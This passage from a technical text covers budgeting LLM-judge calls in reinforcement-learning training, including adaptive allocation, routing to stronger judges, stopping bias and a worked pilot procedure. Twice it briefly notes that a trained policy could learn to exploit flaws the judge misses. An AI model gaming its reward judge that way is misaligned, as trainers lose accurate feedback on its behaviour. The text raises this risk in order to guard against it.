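So far every response has received the same number of calls. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) give more calls to responses whose scores vary more. Their method scores every response a fixed number of times, estimates each variance, and then repeatedly gives the next call to the response with the highest estimated variance divided by the number of calls it has already received. They tested it by resampling stored scores for 1,000 responses. With GPT-4.1 nano judging helpfulness, the largest error in any mean score was 0.265 after 50,000 adaptive calls, compared with 0.291 after 100,000 calls divided equally.

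Halving the number of calls would be hard to achieve in training, which can rarely use more than a few calls per response. The test used 50 to 100, including about 20 for the warm-up alone, and a badly chosen warm-up setting removed the gain. Variance estimates from only a few calls are also unreliable. If a judge gives a 9 on 80% of calls and a 1 on the rest, three calls all return the same score 52% of the time, which makes the estimated variance zero. Lee and colleagues guard against this by adding a margin to every estimated standard deviation.

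The more basic problem is that Saha and colleagues minimize the largest error, whereas gradient variance depends on the sum of squared errors. Suppose two responses have noise with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and there are eight calls to divide between them. Giving each response four calls results in a total variance of 1/4 + 9/4 = 2.5. Dividing the calls in proportion to the variances, as Saha and colleagues' method does in the limit, gives the responses 0.8 and 7.2 calls and a total of 1.25 + 1.25 = 2.5. These two totals are equal for any set of variances. To reduce the total, calls should be proportional to the standard deviations. Here that means two calls and six calls, for a total of 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, which is 20% lower. The general formula that Lee and colleagues derive includes both rules as special cases.

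A different approach is to use a compute-heavy judge only for responses that a lighter scorer is likely to get wrong. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model that compares two responses and estimates its uncertainty from how far the pair lies from its training data. When the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the pair goes to DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that may judge unfamiliar material better. They don't send it pairs just because the predicted preference is close, since people may disagree about such pairs and a stronger judge can't settle that.

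| Share of pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench accuracy, most uncertain pairs | RewardBench accuracy, random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending 9.2% of the pairs to the judge therefore achieved 38% of the possible improvement. The judge also took longer on uncertain pairs. The whole evaluation took 245 seconds with 9.2% of pairs chosen by uncertainty, 208 seconds with the same number chosen at random, and 1,113 seconds when every pair went to the judge.

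Xu and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on about 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Routing 18.3% of the pairs to a stronger judge, or about one judge call per prompt, raised the win rate on Arena-Hard from 28.1% without the judge to 29.8%. Random routing of a similar share gave 28.5%, and the untrained model scored 24.5%. The differences between the trained policies are small, and one random-routing run scored 26.5%, lower than training without the judge. Either the results vary by a point or two between runs, or occasional verdicts from a stronger judge can make the policy worse. Such verdicts could do so because the method treats each one as nearly certain, so a routed pair can produce a much larger reward difference than a pair scored by the reward model.

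Routing can reduce persistent error, but only if the uncertainty estimate notices unfamiliar responses and the stronger judge doesn't share the cheap scorer's mistakes.

### Bias from adaptive stopping

Deciding whether to score again after seeing the scores can bias the reward, even if every call is unbiased. Take the judge that gives a 9 on 80% of calls and a 1 on the other 20%, so that the expected score is 7.4. A trainer might call it twice, stop if the scores agree, and otherwise make two more calls and average all four. The scores are both 9 with probability 0.64 and both 1 with probability 0.04. In the remaining 32% of cases, the average of the four is 6.2 in expectation. The average reward is therefore

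0.64 × 9 + 0.04 × 1 + 0.32 × 6.2 ≈ 7.78

This is 0.38 too high, and the same error recurs whenever the policy writes this kind of response. It arises because scoring stops if the judge happens to miss the flaw twice and gives two 9s, whereas a 1 that reveals the flaw usually triggers more calls, which dilute it. A policy could therefore learn to write responses whose flaws the judge catches only occasionally.

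One remedy is to use the first two scores only to decide how many more calls to make, always making at least one, and to compute the reward from the new calls. This removes the bias but wastes the first two calls. Basing the decision on something other than the scores takes fewer calls. It could depend on the type of prompt or, as in Xu and colleagues' method, the response's distance from the training data.

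Adaptive sampling of responses has a similar weakness when the judge is noisy. *Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (Nomand, Voss and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stops sampling a prompt early if its responses all seem to be right or all wrong, and moves on to another prompt. With exact checkers, the method used 22% fewer responses than generating full groups and discarding the uniform ones, but accuracy was slightly lower. If a checker flips 10% of its verdicts, however, a group of eight right answers looks mixed 57% of the time, and the method would keep such groups and train on the noise.

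### A budgeting procedure

The following procedure combines the rule for calls with a check for persistent error. The numbers are invented, but the costs and noise levels are realistic for a medium-sized model with a language-model judge.

1. *Run a pilot.* The trainer samples eight responses to each of 100 prompts and has the judge score each response four times, with the settings it will use in training. Within prompts, the noise variance σ² comes out at 1.2 and the variance of the judge's expected scores at 1.0.
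2. *Check for persistent error.* A trusted scorer grades four of the responses to each prompt on the same scale. Within prompts, the differences between the judge's mean scores and the trusted scores have a variance of 0.7. Subtracting σ²/4 = 0.3 for the remaining noise leaves τ² = 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.06. If the error is independent of the true reward, s² is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.
3. *Measure the costs.* Generating and training on one response takes 12 GPU-seconds, and one judge call takes 3.
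4. *Compute m\*.* The formula gives √(1.2/1.0) × √(12/3) ≈ 2.2. The product of variance and cost is 33.0 with one call, 28.8 with two and 29.4 with three, so the trainer chooses two.
5. *Compare ways to spend more.* With two calls, each response costs 18 GPU-seconds. Spending 10% more on responses would lower the gradient variance by 9.1%. Spending it on judging would pay for a third call on 60% of the responses and lower the variance by 7.5%. More responses are therefore slightly better.
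6. *Test a better scorer.* A larger judge costs 9 GPU-seconds per call. On the responses with trusted scores, its noise variance is 0.5 and its persistent error has a variance of 0.1.

If noise is the only error counted, the smaller judge is more efficient, because its compute per call times its noise variance is 3.6, compared with 4.5 for the larger judge. Including persistent error makes the larger judge more efficient. With one call to the larger judge, the expected scores have a variance of 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7, so the product of variance and compute is (0.7 + 0.5) × 21 = 25.2, 12.5% below the lowest figure for the smaller judge.

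The larger judge also increases the gain that training can achieve. In the Gaussian model described earlier, a policy at a fixed divergence achieves a fraction √(s²/(s² + τ²)) of the best possible gain. This fraction is 77% with the smaller judge and 93% with the larger one, and extra responses or calls to the smaller judge would not close the gap. The trainer should therefore switch to the larger judge, even though each response takes 21 GPU-seconds instead of 18.

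After the switch, noise accounts for 42% of the variance and judging uses 43% of the compute. Because these shares are nearly equal, any further compute should go to more responses or more updates, with the group size chosen as Cheng and colleagues suggest. If the trusted scores had instead shown that the smaller judge's persistent error was negligible, the trainer would have kept that judge and called it twice.

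The pilot takes at most about 7.4 GPU-hours, while a training run of 500 updates with 512 responses each would take about 1,500 with the larger judge. The pilot's 3,200 calls to the smaller judge take 2.7 GPU-hours, generating its 800 responses takes at most another 2.7, and calling the larger judge twice for each of the 400 trusted responses takes 2. Trusted grades from human experts could cost far more than all of this compute, which is a reason to collect them for a few hundred responses rather than thousands.

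The trainer should repeat the measurements during the run, because the policy's responses change. If the responses become more alike, so that the variance of the larger judge's expected scores falls from 0.7 to 0.2, m* rises from about 1 to 1.8 and a second call becomes worthwhile. If the trusted scores show that τ² has grown instead, the policy may have found an error to exploit, and the trainer should spend the money on a better scorer.
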